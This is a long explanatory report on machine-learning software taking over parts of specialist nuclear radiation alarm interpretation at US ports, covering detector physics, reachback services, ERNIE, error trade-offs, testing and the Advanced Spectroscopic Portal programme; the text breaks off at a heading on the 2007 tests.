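# Replacing Specialist Operators with AI in Nuclear Detection

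## How radiation alarms are raised and who interprets them

Nuclear detection is the search for lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material and for signs of secret nuclear tests. Governments install detectors at seaports, land crossings and airports, and police officers carry smaller ones through city streets. Monitoring stations around the world record the traces explosions leave in the ground, sea and air. Most of the radiation that triggers border alarms is harmless. Granite, fertiliser and hospital patients all emit it, so someone must determine what caused each alarm and whether it matters. In the United States, the hard cases go to specialists (physicists, engineers and spectroscopists) trained to interpret radiation data. Machine-learning software, running inside the detector or on a computer beside it, now does part of their work, and officers without that training can act on its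 results.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), handles more than a million passengers and pedestrians, over 70,000 pieces of cargo and conveyances, and over 300,000 private vehicles on a typical day, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022). In October 2020, CBP had 1,250 radiation portal monitors to scan incoming traffic. A portal monitor is a fixed pair of detector panels, one on each side of a lane, that traffic passes between. CBP could hardly station a physicist at every monitor, so when one signals, an officer investigates, and a scientist elsewhere answers the questions that the officer cannot.

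### What a detector measures

A radioactive isotope is a form of an element whose unstable nuclei give off radiation as they decay. In *Machine Learning for Applied Nuclear Physics*, a set of seminar slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Salathe (2022) compares the kinds of radiation as signals. Alpha and beta particles travel only a short way. Neutrons penetrate well but have a continuous range of energies, so they are more useful for detecting a source than for identifying it. Gamma rays also penetrate well, and each isotope emits them at characteristic energies, so a detector can register them from outside a vehicle, and a good one can help identify the isotope.

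Each gamma ray that interacts with a detector produces a pulse whose height corresponds to the energy the ray deposited. Electronics sort the pulses into narrow energy bins, and the counts in these bins form a gamma-ray spectrum. A simple alarm uses only the gross count, which is the total across all bins, and the portal signals when that total rises far enough above the usual level. Identification requires the whole spectrum, because two loads can produce the same total with different counts in each bin. The useful features are photopeaks, the bumps that form where gamma rays of one energy have deposited all of it in the detector.

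How clearly those peaks stand out depends on the detector material. Portal panels commonly use polyvinyl toluene, a plastic scintillator, which flashes when radiation strikes it. Manufacturers can make it in large slabs at moderate cost, and a large slab catches many gamma rays from a moving truck. But the plastic is mostly carbon and hydrogen, which are light elements, so a gamma ray tends to bounce off an electron and escape with some of its energy. The pulse then records only the energy left behind, and the spectrum comes out as a smooth slope with few or no peaks. Plastic panels are therefore good at detecting that a vehicle is more radioactive than usual but poor at identifying the isotope responsible, although comparing broad energy bands still yields some information.

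Sodium iodide crystals contain iodine, a heavy element that helps them absorb the full energy of gamma rays. The resulting photopeaks are broad, so neighbouring peaks can merge. Germanium is a semiconductor in which radiation frees electric charge directly. Its peaks are narrow enough to separate lines that sodium iodide blurs together. Germanium detectors cost more and need cooling by liquid nitrogen or an electric cooler, so many handheld identifiers use sodium iodide instead.

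Even a good spectrum needs interpreting, generally by a human analyst who matches it against templates or fits it as a mixture of known sources (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, 2023). Material between the source and the detector changes the spectrum's shape, as does scattering from the surroundings. Salathe calls the variability of background radiation the biggest challenge in searching a city. Building materials contain differing amounts of potassium, uranium and thorium, rain washes radon decay products out of the air, and cosmic radiation adds to the count. The count therefore changes as a detector moves down a street, even when nobody has left a source there.

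### One truck at a port of entry

A truck carrying ceramic tiles can set off an alarm when it drives between the panels, because the natural radioactive material in the tiles pushes the count above the threshold. According to *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the truck then goes to a secondary inspection area, in some cases after passing through a second portal to confirm the alarm. An officer there uses a handheld detector to find out what is emitting the radiation.

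The handheld instrument is a radioisotope identifier. It records a spectrum, compares it with a library of isotopes, and displays a name. A CBP directive requires officers to resolve every confirmed alarm in secondary screening, where the port has it, by identifying the material or device that caused the alarm and assessing its potential threat. Threats under the directive include weapons and weapon material, industrial and medical isotopes, and hazardous levels of radiation from any source.

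The truck carrying tiles leaves quickly because the identifier shows natural isotopes and the radiation level is low. CBP's *Radiation Detection Protocols* (2011) gives a similar rule for general cargo: officers release it when the level is low and the isotope is of no concern, and hold it when the level is high. CBP issued this fact sheet nine days after the Fukushima accident began, and much of it concerns contaminated goods and travellers. It also states that natural sources cause the vast majority of detections in sea containers.

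If the display instead shows no isotope, two possible isotopes, or one that a weapon might contain, the officer holds the truck and sends the data to a specialist, a step called reachback. CBP's own scientists usually look first and can pass a case to the national laboratories for more help. If the specialist finds an innocent explanation, the officer releases the truck. Otherwise the case escalates, and other agencies may send teams, seize the material or start legal action.

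The officer decides whether to isolate the truck, how to take the measurement, when to ask for help, and whether to release the truck or hold it. The specialist interprets the spectrum to determine which isotopes are present, whether any is weapon material, how active the source is, and how much risk it carries. CBP describes its scientists as experts and advisers, so the formal decision stays at the port. In practice, an officer who cannot read a spectrum has little basis for overruling a physicist, and the same will be true when a program interprets the spectrum.

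### Reachback since 2002

The Energy Department's reachback service, Radiological Triage, grew out of an incident in January 2002, when someone found toy soldiers with powder in them and early results suggested highly enriched uranium. According to the department's *Radiological TRIAGE*, a set of training slides from 2013, scientists at three national laboratories reviewed the data and found depleted uranium instead, so the threat was low. The uranium contained about 0.25% of the isotope uranium-235, compared with about 0.7% in natural uranium and far more in weapon material. The department set up the service to make the same expertise available at short notice.

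A field team that calls Triage sends the spectrum of the unknown object, along with a background measurement, a calibration measurement, details of the detector, and photographs. The analysts need the extra files to separate the object from its surroundings and check that the energy scale is right. The service aims to acknowledge a request within ten minutes. Two nuclear scientists then analyse the data independently with different software, discuss their results by telephone, and give an answer within 30 to 60 minutes of the request. According to the slides, the service is meant to prevent a full-scale response when there is no threat, and to raise the alarm if the threat looks serious.

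*U.S. Government Capabilities to Support Analysis of Gamma Ray Data* (Mercer, Blackadar and colleagues, 2005), an early account by people at the three weapons laboratories that did the work, reports that analysts at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were on call around the clock in seven-day rotations. At least two laboratories responded to every event so that one could check the other. By July 2005 they had supported 126 real events and more than 200 drills, with CBP the heaviest user. About a quarter of the events concerned special nuclear material or similar substances, usually because an instrument had falsely identified them and only rarely because they were present.

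Instruments gave those wrong names partly because some medical and industrial isotopes emit gamma rays very close in energy to those of a threat isotope. A sodium iodide identifier may be unable to tell the two apart, particularly if its calibration has drifted, and sometimes even a germanium detector cannot. Instruments also mistook natural or depleted uranium for highly enriched uranium, the same error that had prompted the programme. To explain other alarms, analysts needed information that was not in the spectrum. Foreign hospitals, for instance, often use different radioactive drugs from American hospitals, so a traveller may set off an alarm with an isotope that American officers seldom see. The analysts therefore kept up with changes in nuclear medicine. They also collected unusual solved cases from other agencies to use in later ones.

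Mercer and colleagues expected commercial identifiers to keep improving but still thought that expert human analysts would be needed "for many years to come". They were such analysts themselves, writing about the software of 2005. Their figures show that specialists handled 126 events in roughly three and a half years, or about three a month, out of an enormous flow of traffic. Officers and CBP's scientists had settled nearly everything else, so good performance on routine alarms doesn't show that a program can handle the cases that reach a weapons laboratory.

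CBP had meanwhile built its own service, a technical data and "tele-forensics" centre that its laboratory division opened at the National Targeting Center in December 2003. An archived, undated CBP web page, *Organization and Operations*, describes the later Teleforensic Center as staffed around the clock by scientists who help field personnel resolve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. State and local police got a separate service, Regional Reachback, which takes calls through the DHS Joint Analysis Center. *DHS Regional Reachback Rapid Expert Radiation Alarm Assistance*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, dates the programme to 2006 and lists its uses as verifying routine results, interpreting unknown identifications and, if necessary, notifying national response teams.

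*The Importance of Technical Reachback in the Adjudication of Radiation Alarms*, a 2009 conference paper from Livermore, makes the general case for giving operators access to trained spectroscopists. It starts from the conflict between finding threat material reliably and recognising harmless material fast enough to keep trade moving. Equipment and procedures achieve some of both, but ambiguous cases will remain. If operators cannot reach spectroscopists to resolve them, the paper argues, the system will probably suffer "an unacceptable number of response operations" and delays in resolving alarms. Livermore supplied some of those spectroscopists, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible. An officer who must resolve an alarm and cannot interpret it can only hold a truck that may be harmless or call out a response team. The argument establishes that ambiguous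 spectra need quick interpretation, but not that a person has to do it, and the software of 2009 gave little reason to consider an alternative.

### The arrangements in 2025 and 2026

Both services have lasted in some form. *LabVantage Solutions Awarded $22.3 Million U.S. Customs and Border Protection Contract*, a software supplier's announcement carried by The Scientist in November 2025, listed the 24/7 Teleforensic Center among CBP's laboratories and "radiation/nuclear reach back" among their activities. At the Energy Department, *DOE Triage & Field Techniques* (Marsh, 2019) was still teaching military support teams how to collect spectra for Triage. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, now groups its emergency work under one name. In October 2025, its web page *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* listed remote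 technical support and expertise in spectroscopy, along with radiological assistance teams at 12 national laboratories. NEST's members are laboratory staff who volunteer for the duty, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) explains, and some are on call to deploy anywhere in the world.

The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), which bought the detectors, took over the portal programme in 2006, and in 2018 its duties passed to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). The DHS appropriations act for 2026, which became law on 30 April, dismantled CWMD and divided its work among other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), CBP received $4 million for portal support and $36 million to buy large detection systems. The Federal Emergency Management Agency received $34 million for Securing the Cities, the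 programme that equips local police with detectors. Research and development went to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate, and planning of the overall detection system went to the secretary's office. The analysis has no separate line for the state and local reachback programme. These assignments may still change, because the administration's 2027 request, written before the act passed, would move CWMD's research and planning to the department's cybersecurity agency.

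CBP used to operate portals that another office chose and bought for it. It now has the money to buy them itself, and it also employs the scientists who deal with the alarms.

### What can go wrong

People in this field use the word "false" loosely, and the looseness can make one system's figures look better or worse than another's.

A nuisance alarm is caused by real but harmless radiation, as with the truckload of tiles. The detector has worked correctly, but the officer still has to deal with the alarm. *Secondary Reachback* (Biethman, Clifford and colleagues, 2010), a poster by students at Sandia, reproduces a breakdown of alarms by cause. Cat litter accounted for 34% of the loads, medical isotopes for 16%, and abrasives and refractory materials for 8% each. Scouring pads, mica, potash, granite and toilet bowls made up most of the rest.

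A false alarm occurs when there is no radioactive object in the monitored lane. It can result from chance variation in the radiation count, an equipment fault, or rain, which raises background radiation by bringing down radon products. The Sandia students studied another cause, "cross-talk", in which a strongly radioactive vehicle sets off the alarm in the next lane and officers there stop a vehicle with nothing radioactive in it. The poster also counts alarms caused by cat litter as false alarms, whereas GAO treats them as nuisance alarms. The Energy Department's slides use "false positive" for a different error, in which an identifier reports a threat that does not exist.

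A missed detection occurs when threat material passes without an alarm, or when it triggers an alarm but the identifier or a person labels it harmless. The Energy Department's slides mention a test of 15 identifier models whose 1,827 results included such errors, as well as wrong threat reports and answers such as "not in library". According to the slides, many common low-resolution instruments often give an incorrect or incomplete analysis. Threat material can also go undetected when a portal fails. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that portals have no built-in function to warn officers of a failure, so officers have to check them, and that some ports had left the required check out of their local procedures. CBP ordered the ports to correct this in January 2021.

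A missed detection, unlike a nuisance alarm, usually leaves no record, so an agency can estimate how often misses happen only by running tests with objects it has chosen. These tests measure the probability of detection, which is the share of threat objects of a stated kind that a system flags under stated conditions. If a test source passes through a portal 100 times at a given speed and triggers an alarm 95 times, the probability of detection is 0.95 for that source at that speed. It may be quite different for another source, or for the same source in a different load.

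Invented numbers show why agencies want software in the chain and what they risk by adding it. Suppose that a million trucks arrive, that one of them carries threat material, and that portals alarm on 1% of harmless trucks. Officers then face about 10,000 alarms, of which at most one matters. A program that clears nine in ten of the harmless ones would save them some 9,000 inspections. Now suppose that the program also clears one in twenty of the threat loads that reach it. With *p* for the probability that the portal signals and *q* for the probability that the program lets the alarm stand, a threat load gets through to an officer with probability

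*p* × *q* = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

The rates for each further stage multiply in the same way. A later check can remove harmless alarms but cannot catch a threat load that an earlier stage has let through.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces nuisance alarms but increases missed detections, and lowering it does the opposite. Better analysis of the same data can in principle reduce both, which is the main technical argument for machine learning in nuclear detection. Salathe hopes for better performance from the same hardware, or the same performance from cheaper hardware, and adds that users should be able to adjust an algorithm by choosing a meaningful quantity, such as its false-positive rate.

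### Three degrees of automation

Software has long helped interpret radiation data, so "automation" covers very different arrangements. They differ in who sees the data after the program has run.

In the most limited arrangement, software advises a specialist, who can see the spectrum and reject the program's answer if the spectrum does not support it. Triage analysts already worked this way in 2005, using a reference database of more than 2,000 detector responses and programs that model a whole spectrum. PeakDoctor, a tool then in development, largely automated the work of picking out a spectrum's features and testing explanations for them, but let the analyst intervene.

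When software advises an officer, the officer has much less information to judge by. One example, less familiar than the handheld identifier, is Secondary Reachback, the DHS programme that the Sandia students' poster describes. It drew on physicists at the three weapons laboratories, and Sandia wrote software to help analyse stored portal data and build "signatures" of threatening and harmless loads. This gave CBP officials another way to judge an unusual vehicle. The specialists' knowledge was built into the software in advance, so no specialist needed to look at the individual truck. An officer who doubts the software's answer can still call for help.

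In the most automated arrangement, software clears an object and no person looks at it. Every portal with an alarm threshold has always done this for vehicles that fall below the threshold. Some newer methods also clear vehicles that would once have caused an alarm. PNNL (2016) described revised portal settings that do this for harmless cargo, so officers no longer see those alarms. ERNIE, a machine-learning program for US port monitors, addresses the same kind of alarm. An inspector can write down and check a threshold on a count, but this is harder with a trained model, whose rule may consist of thousands of numbers.

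Whether software can safely replace specialists depends first on how often it makes each kind of error under realistic conditions. To be fair, it should be compared with the current chain of identifier, officer and reachback, which also makes mistakes. Overall accuracy is of little use for this comparison because it can be high even when the software misses a few threats, if it correctly identifies many harmless loads such as cat litter.

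The errors are harder to find when a program's reasoning is opaque. Salathe describes a contest on simulated street data in which entrants had to detect, name and locate a source. The Berkeley entry modelled each spectrum as a sum of learned components with no negative weights, so that a person could read each term as a contribution from a source or background. It won the contest among national laboratories but came thirteenth in the public one, where a group of neural networks took first place without using any source templates. Salathe attributes the difference to the better entries' use of timing information, so the result does not show that a readable method must lose. Salathe still lists making neural networks interpretable as future work. The program that Komkov and colleagues propose for arms-control inspections is opaque on purpose. A warhead's spectrum is secret, so the program never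 stores the full spectrum and shows the inspector only the final class. It reached 86% accuracy on simulated data, compared with 89% for a version without that protection, and an inspector who suspected an error would have no spectrum to check.

Human checking can also weaken even if the written procedure does not change. Officers call reachback specialists when they doubt a result. An identifier that displays a wrong answer with high confidence removes that doubt, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer without enough independent checking, makes officers even less likely to call. Over time, the specialists can also lose skill, because they have maintained it through drills and unusual real cases, and software that resolves more of the alarms will send them fewer of those cases.

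Accountability is already hard to trace when only people are involved. If a dangerous load gets through today, an investigator can ask the officer what the identifier showed and the scientist what the spectrum meant. If a trained model were also involved, the investigator would also have to question the developers who chose the training data, the officials who accepted the test results and whoever set the alarm rate. Some of those officials may have worked for CWMD, which no longer exists.

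## Machine-learning software in US port monitors

CBP first cut its nuisance alarms without machine learning. Most portals had used the same settings, whatever cargo they handled. In April 2014 the agency began replacing these with Revised Operational Settings, which differ from portal to portal. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), the laboratory's analysts studied each portal and its cargo, then worked out what CBP would gain at several possible settings. CBP picked one, and the laboratory's staff entered it at the next annual calibration.

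The old settings depended mainly on the total amount of radiation. The new ones put more weight on its energy, which even a plastic panel can measure roughly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty lane gives 600 counts in a low energy band and 400 in a high one, a ratio of 1.5. A load of tiles might raise the counts to 900 and 600, and another source might raise them to 1,050 and 450. Both loads total 1,500 counts, so an alarm based on the total can't distinguish them. But the tiles contain the same natural isotopes as the ground and leave the ratio at 1.5, while the other source raises it to about 2.3. An alarm based on the ratio can go off for the other source but not for the tiles.

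By January 2016 CBP was using the new settings at its top 26 seaports, at 16 land crossings and on its mobile portals. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at the seaports and 44% at the land crossings. That meant over 230,000 fewer alarms a year and saved more than 57,000 hours of processing time. CBP moved more than 88 officers to other duties, a saving that the laboratory put at over $10 million a year. It expected to save another $55 million over ten years, because ports would need fewer portals to confirm alarms in secondary inspection. Staff at 70% of the sites reported that lighter congestion had made their site safer.

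These figures work out at about 15 minutes per alarm, but only about 650 hours per officer, roughly a third of a working year, so perhaps several officers dealt with each alarm, or CBP had to staff inspection areas even when no truck was waiting. The numbers come from the laboratory that designed the settings. It also states that the portals now detect threats better, but gives no detection rate from before or after the change. The claim is plausible, since software that ignores tiles can be set to alarm more readily on other things, but a fall in alarms is not evidence for it.

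### From portal measurement to recommended action

ERNIE (Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation) is a program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that learns from examples when to raise an alarm. The idea of using machine learning on plastic portal monitors is older than ERNIE. For example, *The use of artificial neural networks in PVT-based radiation portal monitors* describes an attempt to extract more from the monitors' limited energy information using neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns by adjusting many numerical weights. The aim was to reduce nuisance alarms and keep detection high, so that operators could raise the threshold on the total count.

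*User Interface Design and Development* (Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues, 2013), an internship report from Livermore, describes how ERNIE turns measurements into advice. A typical portal has four plastic detectors, plus sensors that register the presence of a vehicle. The software turns the readings from one passage into features, which are numbers that summarise the scan so the model can compare it with others. The interns' plots show gamma scans against both time and distance, so some features probably describe where along the vehicle the radiation came from. The trained model makes a prediction from the features, and the program turns that prediction into a recommended action for the officer. Carnegie Mellon University helped with the machine learning, and PNNL and the US Department of Transportation also took part.

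Dueno Ortiz, a computer science student, designed the officer's screen and revised it at least 12 times to address the agencies' concerns. The job also involved converting code to Java from MATLAB, a research tool too heavy to install easily on the computers at the portals. In the demonstration version, the program runs through scans until it finds an alarm, then displays plots and other information to help the officer decide.

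ERNIE's designers call it decision support, which is accurate for the vehicles it flags. When it doesn't flag a vehicle, its result is final unless someone stops the vehicle for another reason.

Three years later, ERNIE was still being tested. Fotion (2016), in *Optimizing the Performance of Radionuclide Identification Software*, reported that it was silently collecting data at the port of Tacoma, Washington, to help improve the software. The team hoped it would eventually reduce false positives without adding false negatives. Fotion, another Livermore intern, also described ERNIE as naming the isotope it found, which is more ambitious than recommending an action and hard to do with plastic panels.

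### ERNIE at work

CBP officials told GAO that by April 2022 the agency had added ERNIE to at least 60 portals at US seaports. That was roughly one in twenty of all the portals CBP had in late 2020. The officials said nuisance alarms had fallen tenfold at one of these ports.

How the tenfold cut compares with the 78% reduction that seaports had achieved by retuning depends on the starting point. If the officials measured from the retuned level, ERNIE removed nine-tenths of the alarms that retuning had left. If they measured from the old universal settings, retuning alone might have cut 100 alarms to 22, and ERNIE then cut the 22 to 10. GAO's account of the port doesn't state the starting point or give a detection rate. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab technologies continue to protect the nation*, which marks 20 years since the attacks of September 2001, credits ERNIE with dramatically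 reducing the burden on border agents but gives no figures.

ERNIE relies on data from plastic panels, which degrade. A panel that has lost sensitivity produces fewer nuisance alarms, so a port manager looking only at the alarm log could mistake a failing panel for an improvement in the software. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that CBP examined 1,095 panels in 2018 and replaced those in urgent need, but had not examined them again by the time of the 2022 audit. CWMD offered to analyse the panels if CBP supplied the data, but CBP declined. CBP did recalibrate its portals and track how often they were available, but the auditors pointed out that an available portal may still be unable to detect a threat.

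It is unclear how many portals run ERNIE in late 2026. In 2022 CBP intended to extend it to the land borders. Officials from CBP and CWMD thought it might also reduce nuisance alarms on the replacement portals CWMD was buying, but they said the software could not start learning until those portals were in place, and they did not know how long the improvement would take. Their caution makes sense, because a model fitted to one type of panel and one port's cargo may do worse with other panels or at other ports. GAO later reported that CWMD was still trying to lower the nuisance alarm rate of the portals it had bought.

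The goal has outlasted CWMD. The budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.9 million to upgrade portals and reduce nuisance alarms at certain busy ports, according to *The Trade Perspective*, a summary by the consultancy CT Strategies. CT Strategies also reports that the request for 2027, by which time CBP had taken over the programme, included $21 million, partly to deploy a limited number of portals. Neither figure shows how much would go to software. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes the latest public inventory of DHS's uses of AI, but an entry in that inventory is little evidence of how well a system detects nuclear material.

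Livermore has meanwhile taken the research further. McFerran's *Breakthrough Performance with Context Constrained Radiation Measurements* describes a project to adjust a detector's model in real time, using information from other sensors or a person at the scene to narrow the training data to relevant cases. Simon Labov and Karl Nelson, who led the ERNIE interns' work in 2013, co-wrote a related paper on roadside detectors. A model that adapts to its surroundings might work well in a busy port, but it would be harder to test because evaluators would have to check it in each situation it adapts to.

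### What a tenfold cut can hide

A tenfold cut in nuisance alarms could look like a complete success and still make a port less safe. Suppose a million containers pass through a hypothetical port each year and 2% of them cause nuisance alarms, so officers search 20,000 containers. New software cuts these alarms to 2,000. At 15 minutes per search, the port saves 4,500 hours a year, and everybody there notices the difference within a week.

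Suppose the new software also lowers the probability of detecting a threat load from 95% to 90%. The risk that a threat load gets through then doubles, from 5% to 10%. If one threat load arrives every ten years, the average interval between misses shrinks from 200 years to 100. But no agency has records long enough to show the difference, even if it learned of every miss.

Whether a cut in alarms has to cost detection depends on how well the software separates harmless loads from dangerous ones. Imagine that it gives every load a score and signals when the score exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose that the scores of harmless loads form a standard bell curve centred on 0, and that those of threat loads form a curve of the same width centred on *d*. Then

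nuisance alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

probability of detection = Φ(*d* − *t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Raising *t* lowers both rates, while better software increases *d*, the distance between the two curves. Real scores are messier than this, and each kind of threat has its own *d*, but the arithmetic shows what choices an agency has.

| Arrangement | *d* | *t* | Nuisance alarms per million | Probability of detection | Threat loads missed per 100 |
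|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, old threshold | 3.70 | 2.05 | 20,000 | 95% | 5 |
| Old software, higher threshold | 3.70 | 2.88 | 2,000 | 79% | 21 |
| New software, chosen for few alarms | 4.16 | 2.88 | 2,000 | 90% | 10 |
| New software, chosen to keep detection | 4.16 | 2.51 | about 6,000 | 95% | 5 |

The new software in this example is better than the old, which could make the same tenfold cut in alarms only if detection fell to 79%. With the new software, the agency could have cut alarms from 20,000 to about 6,000 without missing any more threats. Cutting them further to 2,000 saves another 4,000 searches but doubles the misses. An official who sees only the alarm count will want the 2,000, and a vendor can truthfully call the software an improvement at either setting.

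ERNIE may not have lowered detection. GAO says it is intended to increase sensitivity to threats as well as reduce nuisance alarms, and because it analyses each scan, it could in principle flag a load that the old rule would have passed. But as the example shows, a tenfold cut in alarms is not enough to infer that detection was maintained.

Retuning involved the same choice, but PNNL's analysts gave CBP an explicit set of alternatives for each portal. With a trained model, developers make part of that choice earlier, when they decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error and what score to judge the model by.

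Fotion's tests of a related Livermore program, the Radionuclide Analysis Kit, show how much the score matters. Precision is the share of a program's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of the isotopes present that it finds. The F-score combines them:

*F* = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 favours recall and suits an agency that mainly wants to avoid misses, while a β below 1 suits one that mainly wants fewer searches. (Fotion's text reverses these.) Fotion also weighted precision by how often CBP's Teleforensic Center encounters each isotope, reasoning that a mistake over a very rare isotope should count for less than one over a common isotope. This is sensible for judging the officers' daily workload, but the rarest materials at a port include those that the portals are there to find.

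The test used about 100 deliberately difficult spectra for each of 82 isotopes to see whether leaving the rare ones out of the program's library would improve its results, but the results got worse. Fotion gives F-scores for three values of β, which imply a recall of about 0.74 and a precision of about 0.54 with the full library. With every isotope rarer than about one in 12,000 removed, recall drops to about 0.57 while precision hardly changes. Weighted precision alone would therefore barely reveal that the program could no longer recognise a whole group of isotopes.

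### Fewer searches, fewer checks

Suppressing nuisance alarms saves time and may also improve inspections. An officer who has inspected hundreds of trucks full of tiles has good reason to expect tiles in the next one. If ERNIE clears most of those trucks, the remaining alarms are more likely to matter, and the officer may take more care over each. Fewer inspections also mean that cargo moves faster and fewer trucks queue in cramped inspection areas. In 2016, GAO reported hundreds of thousands of nuisance alarms a year among more than 20 million containers and 100 million vehicles.

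However, each suppressed alarm means one fewer check by a person. Nearly all of those checks would have found nothing. But an officer with a handheld identifier takes a separate measurement with a different kind of detector, and might correct the portal's mistake.

One can work out how much more careful the officers would have to become. Let *r* be the probability that an officer recognises a threat load after an alarm, and *r*′ the same probability once the needless alarms have gone. With the detection rates from the example, the port as a whole does at least as well as before if

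0.90 × *r*′ ≥ 0.95 × *r*, or *r*′ ≥ 1.056 × *r*.

Officers who used to recognise 85% of threat loads would need to recognise about 90%, which seems possible. If they already recognised more than about 95%, no improvement in their attention could make up for the loss, because *r*′ cannot exceed 1. The argument from attention is therefore strongest where officers now perform badly. CBP would have to test the officers as well as the software to know whether it applies at a given port.

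Unlike the port monitors, CBP's X-ray scanners produce images that a person routinely reviews. Sabatino (2026), testifying to the House of Representatives about CBP's inspections, described drive-through systems that send their images to remote command centres, where officers review them in real time and flag anomalies for further inspection. Only a specialist could usefully review the smooth spectrum from a plastic panel in this way, and software like ERNIE is meant to reduce the need for specialists, who are scarce.

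When an officer resolves an alarm with a search, CBP also learns what produced the scan, and developers need these answers to train and correct a model. Software that suppresses most alarms cuts off most of them. Cargo and the isotopes that hospitals use change over the years, so a model that nobody corrects will gradually fall out of date.

The balance is harder to keep because CBP bears the burden of every needless search and now also runs the portal programme. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a commentator's blog, argues that giving CBP the portals and their staff makes sense, but that replacing CWMD's assistant secretary with a coordinator will reduce the influence of this work within DHS. Both points seem right. CBP knows its ports better than CWMD did, but it has an obvious reason to prefer the setting with 2,000 alarms. The official who could argue for the setting with 6,000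 is now less senior.

### Sampling cleared cargo and planting test sources

The most direct check on suppressed alarms would be to search some of the containers anyway. In the example, officers could inspect a random 1% of the 18,000 containers with suppressed alarms, or 180 containers, which would take about 45 hours a year. This sample would be nearly useless for measuring missed threats. If all 180 containers were harmless, officers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1.7% of suppressed alarms hide a threat, using the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number inspected. Searching all 18,000 would lower that limit to one in 6,000 but eliminate the entire saving from suppressing the alarms.

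Sampling can also show whether the software clears cargo for the right reasons. If inspections kept finding medical isotopes in cargo that the model had classified as naturally radioactive, the errors might be harmless, but CBP would know to investigate why the model was confusing the two. Regular samples would provide new training examples and early notice of changes in cargo as well.

Measuring detection requires seeded tests, in which staff send a known source through a working lane, preferably without telling the officers, and record whether anyone stops it. About 200 passes are usually enough to distinguish software with a 95% probability of detection from software with 90%. The first will miss about 10 on average and the second about 20, and chance usually moves either figure by only three or four. With 20 passes, the averages are one and two misses, which are too close to distinguish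 the two reliably. Tests in live lanes also reveal failures that a study of the software alone would miss, such as a worn panel or an officer who waves the truck through.

An agency can hardly drive weapon material through a busy port 200 times, so testers use weaker or substitute sources, or they add a simulated threat signal to recorded scans of real cargo. A laboratory can run thousands of simulated signals, but developers often train their models on simulated threats as well, because real examples are scarce. *Comparison of Supervised and Un-Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms for Threat Detection*, a 2023 abstract from Los Alamos, notes that such models perform less well when the threats in a test differ from those in the simulation. Researchers call it an "inverse crime" to test a method on data from the same model used to develop it, since the result overstates the method's performance.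 The Los Alamos team therefore examined anomaly detection, in which a program learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags departures from it. This needs no examples of threats, but it may also flag unusual, innocent cargo, so some of the nuisance alarms may return.

CBP could get the most from these methods by combining them before it relies on new software. A silent trial like the one at Tacoma poses little security risk, because the old alarm stays in force and officers still search everything the new program would have cleared. If testers also plant sources during the trial, CBP can compare the two systems' nuisance alarms and detection on the same traffic. Afterwards, it would need to repeat the planted tests on a schedule and keep monitoring the panels. *Radiation Portal Monitor Data File Format for Comprehensive Background Radiation Monitoring*, by Bae, Enders and colleagues,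 proposes a common way to record the background data needed for that monitoring.

Somebody other than the developer should run the tests. Livermore built ERNIE and also reviews the performance of deployed detection systems for DHS, so an outside evaluator would be more convincing, however careful Livermore's staff are. CBP's record with other equipment suggests that it needs outside pressure. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) called on the agency to improve its performance data for the scanners at land crossings. In July 2025, CWMD finished a procedure for finding capability gaps across nuclear detection as a whole. Its officials told GAO that they would carry out the analysis every year, but Congress dissolved the office nine months after the procedure was finished.

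## Two US attempts to buy better automatic portals

Retuning and ERNIE got better results from panels that CBP already had. DHS also tried twice to buy new portals that would screen cargo better. It cancelled the first, the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, in 2011 after six years of work. It expected the second to cut nuisance alarms by up to 99%, but in tests the new portals alarmed more often than the old ones. The outcome of both programmes depended a good deal on who designed the tests and what standard the new portals had to beat.

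### A portal that identifies material

DNDO wanted one machine to do the work of both the plastic portal and the handheld identifier. In 2005 it began developing and testing the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP), which was meant to measure a spectrum as a truck drove past and identify the source.

Identifying isotopes offered a way round the trade-off between nuisance alarms and missed detections. A portal that can identify the natural isotopes in granite can let a truckload of it through without an alarm and still signal for a little plutonium. DNDO hoped ASPs would replace at least some plastic portals in the primary lanes, and both the confirming portal and the handheld identifier in secondary inspection. Reliable identification in secondary inspection would also have left fewer doubtful spectra for reachback specialists.

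*Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (Aloise, 2009), GAO testimony to Congress, put the lifetime cost of a standard cargo ASP at about $822,000, compared with $308,000 for a plastic portal. DNDO's full plan to use both types would have cost about $2 billion. In 2007 Congress barred DNDO from buying ASPs at full scale until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that they offered a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". The Secretary had to certify them separately for primary and secondary inspection.

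DHS had to define the phrase but did not do so until July 2008, after DNDO had already run a round of tests to support certification. Under its definition, ASPs in primary lanes had to detect threats at least as well as plastic portals, do better on highly enriched uranium, and raise fewer nuisance alarms. In secondary inspection, they had to halve the probability of misidentifying special nuclear material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and shorten the average inspection.

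### The tests of 2007

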